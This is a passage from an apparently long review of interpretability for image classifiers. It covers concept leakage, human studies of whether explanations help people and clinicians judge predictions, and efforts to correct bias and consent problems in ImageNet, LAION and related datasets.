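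They also trained classifiers to name the species from the workers' records alone, without the photographs. The best was right 37.5% of the time, while common concept models exceed 70%. The records contain mistakes and omit subtle differences that a network can see, so a model using these concepts could score above 37.5%. Still, the gap is too large to attribute to the concepts without further evidence.

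To find the source of the extra accuracy, the researchers trained new linear classifiers on the models' concept scores. They compared an ordinary jointly trained concept bottleneck with a concept embedding model, which shows the user one score per concept but passes a longer list of numbers for each concept to the label predictor:

| Model | Concept labels | Model's own accuracy | From its scores | From rounded scores |
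|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | By species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding | By species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | By picture | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding | By picture | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

With picture labels, the embedding model's visible scores account for all but about 15 points of its accuracy. A classifier trained on the hidden lists recovered the full accuracy, so the model bases its answer partly on information the user can't see. The ordinary model has little hidden information of this kind, but even its rounded scores identify the species more often than the workers' records do.

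Some of that information comes from outside the named part. In a separate set of models with species labels, Saralajew and colleagues used the BagNet design to limit each concept score to one small patch of the photograph. Accuracy in predicting species from these scores fell from 72% with an ordinary network to 43% with patches 33 pixels square, 32% with 17 pixels and 16% with 9. Concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% to 90.4%, 84.0% and 76.2%. Training the 33-pixel model on species as well as concepts raised species accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy to 70.6%. The researchers concede that swapping the network may change more than the patch size, so these figures don't measure the effect of patch size exactly.

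Small patches show where each score comes from. In the 33-pixel model trained on species labels, the highest response was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model often used the head, which is good for identifying species, to score concepts about the body, wings and tail. Training on picture labels changed the figures to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, but tail and leg concepts were still only at 8% and 4%.

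The researchers then blurred the part that each concept names. In the embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the relevant score fell by only 0.034 on average, barely more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so a user could see a different prediction with almost the same list of reasons.

### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and if a list for classifying animals lacks "scales", a model restricted to that list may be unable to recognise reptiles. Developers then have to choose between a less accurate model and one that uses unnamed information.

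With only 22 concepts on the CUB bird dataset, a model that avoided leakage by training its two parts separately identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A hybrid model that used the same concepts plus 500 unnamed numbers was correct 73.3% of the time. Both predicted the concepts about equally well. Correcting the concepts also helped the hybrid more, provided its training had penalized wrong answers given after all the concepts were corrected.

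Espinosa Zarlenga defines leakage as benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the unnamed part holds all the information about the label that the concepts lack. The second, localisation, is that each concept's contribution to the prediction stays in the component that a user changes when correcting that concept. The wing-colour example fails localisation because the information about the species is in the number that the user overwrites.

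To show that the hybrid uses concepts sensibly, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. An average of 4.31 of the five matched, compared with 4.45 for two training runs of the model without leakage. This suggests that the named concepts keep their roles. It doesn't show that they explain most of the prediction, since 500 smaller weights can have a large combined effect, and the matching weights don't explain the hybrid's 26-point gain in accuracy.

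The defence is persuasive for models that keep unnamed information separate and show how much it contributed. An explanation such as "black wings 30%, unnamed 70%" is obviously incomplete. The defence is much weaker for models whose wing score also contains hidden information about the species.

### Correcting some concepts but not others

Users will rarely check every concept, and correcting only some of them may make a model worse, even if correcting all of them would improve it. Suppose a label depends on the sum of two concept scores whose true values are 1 and 0. If the model predicts 0.7 and 0.3, the errors cancel and the sum is right. Correcting only the first score raises the sum to 1.3, and then correcting the second brings it back to 1.

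*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) proves that the two conditions for benign leakage don't rule out harm. Corrections can increase the error by any chosen amount even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely. The label predictor may have learned to combine a mistaken concept score with the unnamed numbers, so correcting the score alone can make its prediction worse. The theorem doesn't establish how common such cases are.

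Experiments on CUB tested how often correcting concepts makes a hybrid model worse. The researchers drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts, trained hybrid models on each, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without special training, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average loss by 0.0198. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty added, correcting all 50 slightly reduced the average loss, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through a point where the model did worse than before any correction.

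Verghese and colleagues then added a second penalty,

average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

which is zero when each correction helps or makes no difference. The share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%, with almost no change in species accuracy. These percentages make the problem look larger than it was, because an order counts as harmful however small the increase. The worst increase along an order averaged 0.0054 with the first penalty alone and 0.0004 with both. Harm was greater when the concept list left more about the species unexplained, so a short list makes both leakage and unreliable corrections more likely.

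### Similar to whom?

Prototype classifiers explain their decisions with a comparison, "this looks like that", instead of a named concept. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) tested whether pictures that are similar inside the network also look similar. By adding noise too faint for people to notice, they made a prototype of a bird's head match another bird's belly. They also found that JPEG compression, which most people would ignore, could change which prototypes the network matched to a photograph.

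The noise was added deliberately and is unlikely to appear in an ordinary photograph. Compression is a more practical worry, because pictures from different websites or hospitals are often compressed differently. In HIVE, a set of user studies from 2021, Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked people to rate how similar prototypes were to the matching image regions, and found that people's judgements differed from the models'.

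The box around a match can also be misplaced. Saralajew and colleagues note that some newer designs use training to encourage the network's grid to line up with the photograph, but only a design that limits how much of the photograph can affect each cell, such as BagNet, guarantees that it will.

### How a score could earn its name

The best test of a "black wings" score uses birds whose wings are unusual for their species. A black-wing detector and a crow detector have the same output on ordinary crows, so high concept accuracy on those birds doesn't show which one a model has learned. Their outputs differ on a crow with white wings. In 2025, Bader and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind called SUB, with generated pictures of 33 bird species that have unusual attributes.

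If a score for "black wings" passes earlier tests, researchers can test it further by editing ordinary photographs. Changing the wings from black to brown should lower the score, while changing the head or background by a similar amount should not affect it. The same edits can test an autoencoder feature or a single neuron, with an untrained network as the control. To test a prototype, researchers can ask people who can't see the model's scores to rank its matches. Their ranking should be roughly the same as the model's.

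A concept's name also has to match how its score affects the classifier's output. If a user corrects only a "black wings" score that was too low, black-winged species should become more likely. Over many pictures, such corrections should improve the model's answers on average. An autoencoder feature named for wing colour needs a similar test. Researchers weaken the feature and check whether the classifier gets worse at telling apart species that differ in wing colour.

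## Do explanations help people judge a classifier?

Even if a "black wings" score passes every test of whether it measures black wings, a birdwatcher who reads it may still accept the wrong species. An explanation can be faithful to the classifier without being useful, and people can find an unfaithful one persuasive, so researchers also have to test explanations on people.

Studies of whether explanations help usually give participants one of four tasks: decide whether a prediction is right, predict what the classifier will answer for a new picture, look for a shortcut that the researchers planted, or make a decision, such as a diagnosis, with the classifier's help. The last task is closest to practical use, but good advice helps people with or without an explanation, so these studies need a comparison group that gets the same advice without the explanation.

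Average accuracy can also hide over-reliance. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 75 of 100 cases and a classifier is right in 80. If the doctor accepts every answer because of the explanations, the doctor's accuracy rises to 80% without correcting any of the classifier's 20 mistakes. If the doctor accepted all the right answers and corrected half the mistakes, accuracy would be 90%. Researchers can tell how an explanation helps only if they report results separately for right and wrong advice.

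### Is this prediction right?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay people photographs with a classifier's label and confidence score, and asked whether each label was right. Some participants saw only this, while others also saw a heatmap or the three training pictures with that label whose network activations were most similar to the photograph's. One type of heatmap came from a program that marks conspicuous objects without access to the classifier. About two thirds of the labels were wrong, and half of these errors occurred because the researchers had altered the picture slightly to fool the classifier.

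| Shown with the label and confidence score | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the similar pictures helped people significantly more than Grad-CAM, which helped no more than a heatmap made without using the classifier. On dog breeds, the similar pictures and one kind of heatmap made people significantly worse at judging the classifier. A lay person can see that a bird lacks a lorikeet's colours, but when the classifier mistakes one dog breed for a nearly identical one, three pictures of the wrong breed seem to confirm its answer.

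The results also depend on the mix of pictures. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered pictures and weighted the rest by how often they occur in practice, people with heatmaps did 2 to 4 points better on ImageNet than people with confidence scores alone. Even the heatmap that ignored the classifier helped this much, so the gain may have come from drawing attention to the object.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) compared Grad-CAM with three classifiers designed to be readable: BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which checks for one prototype after another along the branches of a decision tree. They ran 19 studies with 50 online workers each. In one task, participants saw a prediction about a bird and its explanation, but not the species name, and said whether they believed the prediction.

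| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Kim and colleagues attribute people's belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias. But no group judged predictions without explanations, because a picture with a hidden label would have given them no basis for judging. The results therefore show that people were poor at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but they can't show whether explanations made people more trusting.

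In another task, participants compared explanations for four possible labels and tried to pick the correct one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM, they were right 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong. When asked instead which label a mistaken classifier had chosen, they were right 53.6% of the time. Grad-CAM's maps helped people somewhat in identifying which label the classifier had chosen, but gave them almost no help in judging whether that label was correct.

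The readable designs did worse than Grad-CAM at this task when the classifier was right, with 54.5% for ProtoPNet, 45.6% for BagNet and 33.8% for ProtoTree. However, people in pilot studies had found ProtoTree's full explanations overwhelming, so the researchers showed participants the model's earlier decisions and asked them to make only the last two themselves. They also simplified ProtoPNet's explanations by hiding the similarity scores and sorting the prototypes by class, which *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues misrepresents how such classifiers work. The missing details might have helped participants or confused them further.

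Participants liked having explanations anyway. On average, they said a model without explanations would need 6.2% higher accuracy before they would switch to it for low-risk uses, and 10.9% higher for high-risk ones.

### Predicting the classifier's answers

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its mistakes as well as its correct answers. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 online workers and included the 723 who passed their checks in the analysis. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, usually with heatmaps, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without heatmaps. One group saw heatmaps that did not depend on the classifier, to check whether any coloured map would make people pay more attention.

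The results varied greatly between tasks:

- One classifier told huskies from wolves by the snow or grass behind them. Participants predicted 61.6% of its answers without heatmaps and 82.5% with Grad-CAM. The unrelated heatmaps gave 58.6%.
- Another classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that have similar shapes. Input gradient maps raised accuracy from 75.2% to 84.8%.
- A third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Participants predicted 59.9% of its answers without heatmaps, and no heatmap significantly improved on this. With Grad-CAM they got 53.7%.

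Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show which part of an image the classifier uses, but not which features of that part matter. The location is enough if the classifier uses the snow, but if it uses a fox's ears, the user also needs to know whether their shape, size or colour matters. Heatmaps were indeed less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, although this comes from only three tasks. Automated faithfulness scores did not predict which heatmaps would help people.

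The husky result is the best experimental evidence that heatmaps can help people recognise a shortcut. But the shortcut was large, visible and present in picture after picture, and participants chose between only two answers. Heatmaps did not clearly help people reject the faulty dog classifiers in Adebayo and colleagues' study.

### Concepts as decision aids

In a concept bottleneck model, users can correct a concept and see whether the prediction changes. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of this with UK adults, with 705 participants after exclusions. Each participant classified ten items without feedback. The model was wrong about two of them.

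The researchers gave each participant either no support, the model's label, the label with a list of six concepts marked as detected or not detected, or the same list with concepts they could switch on and off.

The first study asked people to tell legitimate emails from fraudulent ones. Most people have some experience of this, but concepts such as "time pressure" and "operational tone" are matters of judgement. The second used photographs of two similar birds, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow. Few people know these species, but a "striped chest" or "white throat" is easy to check. The researchers chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible, and they checked the labels by hand. This avoided the faults in the CUB labels but made the task easier than it would be in ordinary use.

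| Support | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows, when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Label | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% |

For emails, every kind of support helped, and adding concepts made no significant difference to overall accuracy. For sparrows, only the two groups with concepts did significantly better than the group without support, but they did not significantly outperform people who saw just the label.

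When the model was wrong about an email, people shown fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people shown only the label. This is fairly good evidence that seeing concepts can reduce over-reliance on the model, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.047).

The sparrow study did not repeat that result. Its averages imply that when the model was wrong, participants were right about 69% of the time with no support, 55% with the label, 50% with fixed concepts and 60% with editable concepts. These figures could be off by nearly five points because of rounding, and none of the differences was significant. Still, the overall gain for sparrows came from people getting more photographs right when the model was right, not from catching its mistakes.

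About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. In the sparrow study, participants changed 33% of the wrong concepts but only 5% of the right ones. They classified 88% of photographs correctly when they changed a concept and 79% when they didn't. For emails, changing concepts made no difference to accuracy.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that interactive concepts can improve on a plain label, but this depends on excluding everyone who never edited a concept. The exclusion raises accuracy on sparrows to 86%, just significantly above the label group's 79% (p = 0.049). However, people who choose to edit concepts may be more careful than those who don't, and after the exclusion, random assignment no longer balances the groups on this. The researchers reply that self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same exclusion made no difference for emails. It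 still could be, since being careful may help more when the concepts are easy to check.

The exclusions also fell unevenly across studies and groups. The researchers dropped anyone who failed an attention check or left the browser tab more than three times, which removed 38 of 401 people (9%) from the email study but 209 of 551 (38%) from the sparrow study. Of the 196 who failed an attention check in the sparrow study, 130 had no support, 38 had the label, 19 had fixed concepts and 9 had editable concepts. The checks were written instructions on the screen, and people without support may have missed them because their screens had little other text.

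To keep the groups large enough, the researchers stopped assigning people at random after the first 400 and placed the remaining 151 in the groups that needed more people. Analysing only the first 400 gave the same results, but this analysis doesn't correct for the uneven exclusions. The people who remained in the group without support may have been unusually attentive. If so, the study probably underestimates how much the support helped.

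Trust did not differ significantly between the groups with support, but participants who edited concepts agreed less strongly than the label group that the system could outperform a novice. This may be a healthy response to seeing the system's mistakes, which is why researchers shouldn't use trust to measure benefit.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Medical training does not prevent over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment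 shows how much over-reliance explanations would need to prevent, though it didn't test them.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heatmaps could help. They gave 457 clinicians in 13 US states short descriptions, with chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with predictions from a standard model and some with predictions from a deliberately biased one. A random half of the clinicians saw heatmaps with the predictions.

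| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to 73.0% accuracy without AI. With the biased model, heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped moderately but didn't undo the harm. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians still didn't discount the model's advice enough, even though the heatmaps often gave visible clues to the bias.

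Some trials from 2025 and 2026 had better results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 pictures of melanomas and harmless moles. Explanations in dermatologists' own terms raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for melanomas and moles, by 2.8 points compared with AI that gave no explanation. The comparison is fair, but the gain could come from dermatologists accepting more of the AI's right answers as well as from catching more of its wrong ones. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that the system's predecessor raised dermatologists' trust and confidence. When doctor and system agreed on a diagnosis, trust was slightly higher if they also gave similar reasons (a correlation of 0.087).

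In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed 94 radiographers and students a model's heatmaps and then its diagnoses for hospital X-ray examinations. The model had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. The feedback generally improved participants' accuracy, but not when the model was wrong, and not for students looking at examinations with an injury or disease. Everyone saw both the heatmap and the diagnosis, so the study can't show what the heatmap would add to a diagnosis alone.

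Other studies can't show whether explanations help people or lead them to rely too much on the classifier. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM, but they were reading the same scans for the second time. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it used only cases where the advice was correct.

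*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of explanations, with a median of ten clinicians per study. Of the 33 that measured trust, 24 found an increase. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from wrong advice. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. The two that found a benefit used explanations designed to make clinicians question the advice, for example by presenting opposing arguments.

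The review also counts 23 of 34 studies as showing better decisions, which probably overstates the benefit of explanations. In one of its examples, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were 82.5% accurate unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% when heatmaps were added. The predictions accounted for nearly all of the gain, and the heatmaps' extra 0.8 points were not significant. The only real-time hospital trial that Ud Din and colleagues identified among the stronger studies gave 45 emergency doctors accurate predictions with Grad-CAM maps, and the doctors didn't change their diagnoses.

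Whether an explanation helps also depends on the kind of mistake. Radiologists interviewed for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging, could use one type of explanation to check individual lesions, but not to check the reasoning that led from the lesions to a stage. They had the most trust in the explanation that resembled their own clinical reasoning.

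### Would engineers do better?

Defenders of explanations can reply that most of these participants were the wrong people to test and were given the wrong task. An online worker spent about seven minutes on a Grad-CAM study in HIVE, while an engineer can spend days with one classifier, comparing hundreds of maps, editing pictures and retraining the model. Kim and colleagues agree that an ideal study would use experts or real users, and Colin and colleagues say the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert.

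Researchers have found faults this way, including classifiers' reliance on the copyright tag on the horse pictures and the blue padding around the aeroplanes. These cases show that explanations can help experts, but not how often they do, or whether the same experts would have found the faults as quickly by studying the classifiers' errors.

Nguyen and colleagues tested 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The five who used Grad-CAM judged 68.0% of predictions correctly, and the six who used similar training pictures judged 76.7% correctly. Lay people had scored 72.6% and 76.1%, so expertise brought no obvious advantage. But the groups were tiny, no expert worked without an explanation, and the task was to judge single predictions, not to debug a classifier. It is therefore still plausible that explanations help experts, but this is mostly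 untested.

### A trial that could settle it

To find out, researchers could build a few dozen classifiers for one real task, such as detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. Half would rely on a shortcut, which the researchers would confirm by editing the X-rays, and half would not. Engineers would decide which classifiers to release and report any faults they found. Clinicians would use the classifiers to diagnose patients whose illnesses were already known.

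The researchers would randomly assign each engineer to see predictions alone, predictions with real explanations, or predictions with equally polished explanations from a different classifier. All the engineers would have several days and the same picture-editing tools, so the study would show whether explanations add anything to ordinary testing. The analysis would include everyone assigned to a group, whether or not they used the explanations.

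The main results would be how many faulty classifiers engineers rejected and how many sound ones they released, and how accurate clinicians were when the advice was right and when it was wrong. A trial would need about twice as much data as Jabbour and colleagues' to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point improvement in accuracy when the advice is wrong, judging by the width of their confidence interval. Real explanations would be worth providing if they helped people catch more mistakes than either alternative did, without making them reject more good advice. If the mismatched explanations worked just as well, the benefit would come from making people look again, and a simple prompt to do so might be enough.

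## Can a dataset's assumptions be corrected?

Engineers who test a classifier usually take its labels as given, so testing can't fix a label such as "loser". Fixing it requires changing the dataset, and people disagree about how much such changes can achieve.

Some researchers repair datasets by deleting bad categories, adding pictures from neglected places or balancing the groups of people shown. Crawford and Paglen argue that there is "no easy technical 'fix'", because they think no set of categories is neutral. Part of this dispute is factual, since researchers can measure what a repair does.

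### Repairing ImageNet's person categories

Yang and colleagues, including two of ImageNet's creators, began examining the dataset's 2,832 person categories in September 2018, a year before ImageNet Roulette went online. They looked for categories that could offend people and categories that a picture can't show.

Twelve graduate students from four countries marked each category as offensive, sensitive or safe. Slurs and profanity counted as offensive. Sensitive words, such as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist", were those that can hurt when misapplied. The students were instructed to reject a category if they could think of any reason against it. They rejected 1,593, which Ruiz breaks down into 438 offensive and 1,155 sensitive.

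Many of the remaining 1,239 categories, such as "philanthropist", are inoffensive but hard to recognise in a photograph. For these, Yang and colleagues used a measure from psychology called imageability, which is how easily a word brings a picture to mind. Workers on Mechanical Turk rated each category from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The researchers mixed in 20 test words with obvious answers, such as "skier" and "agnostic", and excluded workers whose typical error on them was two points or more. They kept collecting ratings for a category until three in a row fell within one standard deviation of the average of the earlier ones. If the earlier ratings averaged 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, the next three all had to be 3 or 4. Each category's score was the average of all its ratings. The researchers recommended training only on categories that scored 4 or more, which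 included "rock star" (4.86) but not "bookworm" (3.77).

| Person categories | Number | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |
| Total | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the measure. A word can bring a picture to mind even if no picture could show that it applies to someone. "Daughter" received the maximum score of 5.0, even though every woman is a daughter. Search engines add to the problem by returning the most distinctive pictures for a word. The pictures for "Bahamian" mostly showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions.

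A classifier's accuracy would not have exposed the bad categories. When the researchers trained a network on 143 of the safe categories, it was right 63.8% of the time on those that were easy to picture and 53.0% on the others, a fairly small difference. It reached 89% on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because many of the pictures showed ancient artefacts instead of people.

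Finally, the team had workers record the apparent gender, skin colour and age of the people in 13,900 pictures from 139 of the remaining categories. On average, 6.2% of a category's pictures showed someone with dark skin, but in the "rapper" category 66.4% did. The team did not publish these labels, because a wrong guess about someone's gender or age could distress that person.

Instead, they proposed a website that would balance a category by leaving out pictures of the larger group. Suppose a category has 80 pictures of men and 20 of women. The site would drop two of the pictures of women, so that nobody could be sure how the workers had labelled a missing picture, and return 18 of each. The user would get a balanced category but lose 64 of its 100 pictures. Withholding the labels protected the people in the pictures but made the models somewhat harder to audit.

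### What the repair left in place

Crawford and Paglen welcomed the repair as a first step, but in the statement Ruiz quotes, they doubt that "technical de-biasing" will resolve "the deep issues at work". The curators concede much of this. Yang and colleagues write that calling a category safe means only that the word itself isn't offensive, and that it may still not be "possible, useful, or ethical" to infer it from a picture. They think some uses can be justified, such as identifying swimmers for safety monitoring, but that people should judge each application separately. Neither side thinks deleting insults justifies the labels that remain, but they differ on whether some of those labels can be acceptable in the right setting.

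ImageNet released the repaired version in 2021, with 19,167 categories. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, report that it still contains dehumanising material and pictures of people who never consented. They use the term "automated essentialism" for sorting human identity into fixed categories by appearance alone. Crawford had already criticised the repair, but the paper's count of which versions models use doesn't depend on anyone's view of classification. Of 65 ImageNet-trained models in a popular software library, only one used the repaired version, although 20 dated from after its release. Another 24 used the full 2011 version, which ImageNet's website no longer offers.

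Withdrawing a dataset doesn't change models already trained on it. In 2019, Microsoft took down MS-Celeb, a collection of about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people. Crawford and Paglen point out that people had already downloaded such collections many times, and that deleting them makes it harder to trace a model's faults to the pictures it learned from.

Most of the other models in the survey used the 1,000-category subset, which the repair did not change. The subset's only three categories of people, scuba diver, baseball player and bridegroom, had all been judged safe and easy to picture.

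### Whose bridegroom?

"Bridegroom" had a perfect imageability score. It is also one of the best-known examples of geographic bias. In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues asked workers in Hyderabad, India, to find pictures online of bridegrooms from their own communities. An ImageNet classifier was likely to label these pictures "chain mail". Of the ImageNet pictures whose country the researchers could determine, about 45% came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China.

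They also computed attribution maps for the mistakes. In every case they checked, the map highlighted the man's face, although most of the wrong labels were for clothing. The maps didn't suggest a cause, but the count of pictures by country did. For some other labels, such as "infielder", a baseball position, the workers had trouble finding anyone from their community. Adding more Indian photographs would probably help a classifier recognise Indian bridegrooms, but it wouldn't make "infielder" a useful category in Hyderabad.

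Classifiers have a similar problem with household objects. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues tested commercial services on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500. Dish soap looks different from place to place, and a toothbrush may be in a home without a bathroom. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) lists how pictures from poorer and richer homes differ. Sofas differed mainly in colour and texture, and kitchen sinks in shape, pose and background. A network could learn such differences from more varied examples, so it looks as if better data can fix this problem.

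Better models alone haven't corrected these assumptions. *STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict how a model will do on unfamiliar pictures, tested the method on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs. The models it rated highest were more accurate for every income group, but they gained more percentage points on richer homes. This happens when accuracy rises by the same proportion for every group. For example, if accuracy rises by a fifth, from 50% to 60% for poor homes and from 70% to 84% for rich ones, the gap grows from 20 to 24 points.

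Researchers have also found gaps in models' knowledge of customs. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) reviews several tests, including one from 2024 in which the accuracy of GPT-4V, a long-outdated OpenAI model, ranged from 43% to 72% across 11 countries. In *BLEnD-Vis*, Tan and Zheng (2025) asked image-text models about everyday life in 16 regions. Accuracy fell when they reworded the questions, and a model that could answer a question in words often couldn't answer it from a picture, particularly for regions with less data. The pictures came from an image generator, though, so some may have been stereotyped or wrong.

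These gaps can be at least partly corrected. The same 2025 review describes CultureVerse, a dataset covering 19,682 concepts from 188 countries. Further training on it improved models' answers about culture without reducing their general performance. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) instead revises the categories, grouping household objects by use. Under such a scheme, a sleeping mat could count as a bed instead of being mislabelled as a rug. Someone still has to decide which uses matter, but people who sleep on mats would have little reason to object to this category.

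### Captions and filters instead of a taxonomy

Models such as CLIP learn from captions rather than from a prepared list of nouns, but the people who write captions also make choices. *JEEM* (2025), a study of Arabic dialects, cites research showing that culture affects which objects people mention in a caption and whether they use a general or a specific word.

Selecting pictures by their captions corrects one fault of ImageNet, the similarity of the pictures within each category. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* describes an attempt to rebuild ImageNet by searching only the captions in LAION, a huge collection of web pictures. The new pictures varied far more within each category than ImageNet's, and models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on them. ImageNet's workers had looked at each candidate picture before accepting it, which probably favoured typical examples.

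Using a larger dataset doesn't necessarily correct geographic imbalance. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) examined captions from three large English-language collections that mentioned any of 20 common things, such as a house or a road. The study used a language model to identify the country each caption referred to and a classifier to remove pictures that didn't show the thing mentioned. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the pictures with a known location, compared with 3.8% for all of Africa and 1.8% for South America. A country's share was closely related to the size of its economy (a rank correlation of 0.82). In one of the collections, Re-LAION, the correlation with population was only 0.26.

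More than half the captions gave no location, and for kitchens in Re-LAION the figure was 83%, so the true shares could be quite different. Caption language clearly matters, since South America's share was 26.4% among Spanish captions. Equal numbers of images from each place would not guarantee equal coverage. Re-LAION has more pictures from Norway than from Mexico, but the Norwegian ones vary less, and most show mountains, scenic views or bridges.

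Web collections also go through automatic filters, usually using CLIP. CLIP converts each picture and its caption into two lists of numbers, and the filter keeps the pair only if the lists are similar enough. LAION set its threshold for English captions at a cosine similarity of 0.28. If CLIP doesn't recognise an object, an accurate caption for it may score below the threshold, which leaves the next model fewer examples of that object to learn from.

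DataComp-1B, released in 2023, keeps about 1.4 billion of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues selected them with a CLIP filter and also required the pictures to resemble ones in ImageNet, so ImageNet's choice of categories influenced which pairs were kept, even though DataComp-1B has no categories itself. In 2024, Hong, Agnew and colleagues audited CLIP filtering on the collection that DataComp-1B came from. The filter was more likely to drop material relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men, and some of the groups it excluded most were already rare. The researchers had to infer these groups from the pictures, text and websites, so the rates are approximate.

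A separate filter was also found to have missed sexually explicit pictures. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the largest version of LAION, contained links to more than a thousand pictures of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the collection and, the following year, released a cleaned version called Re-LAION. Few would dispute that this repair was worth making, even though it left deeper questions open.

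Some filtering choices are easy to reverse. Pouget and colleagues found in 2024 that the common practice of keeping only English captions made models worse at recognising objects from poorer households, but improved their ImageNet scores. Training first on captions in all languages and then on English ones improved the models' cultural knowledge without lowering their scores on standard benchmarks. Researchers who judged their filters by ImageNet accuracy would have chosen the English-only data and missed the harm.

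### Asking people first

None of these changes deals with consent. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025), Xiang, Andrews and colleagues at Sony AI present 10,318 photographs of 1,981 paid volunteers from 81 countries and territories, who agreed beforehand to the use of their pictures and can withdraw them later. The volunteers also described their own pronouns and ancestry, so these labels aren't strangers' guesses. ImageNet's team had not published its demographic labels because they were guesses of that kind.

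Detailed labels also help explain errors. Some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and the researchers traced this partly to the greater variety of hairstyles among these people. Buolamwini and Gebru had been unable to separate such causes.

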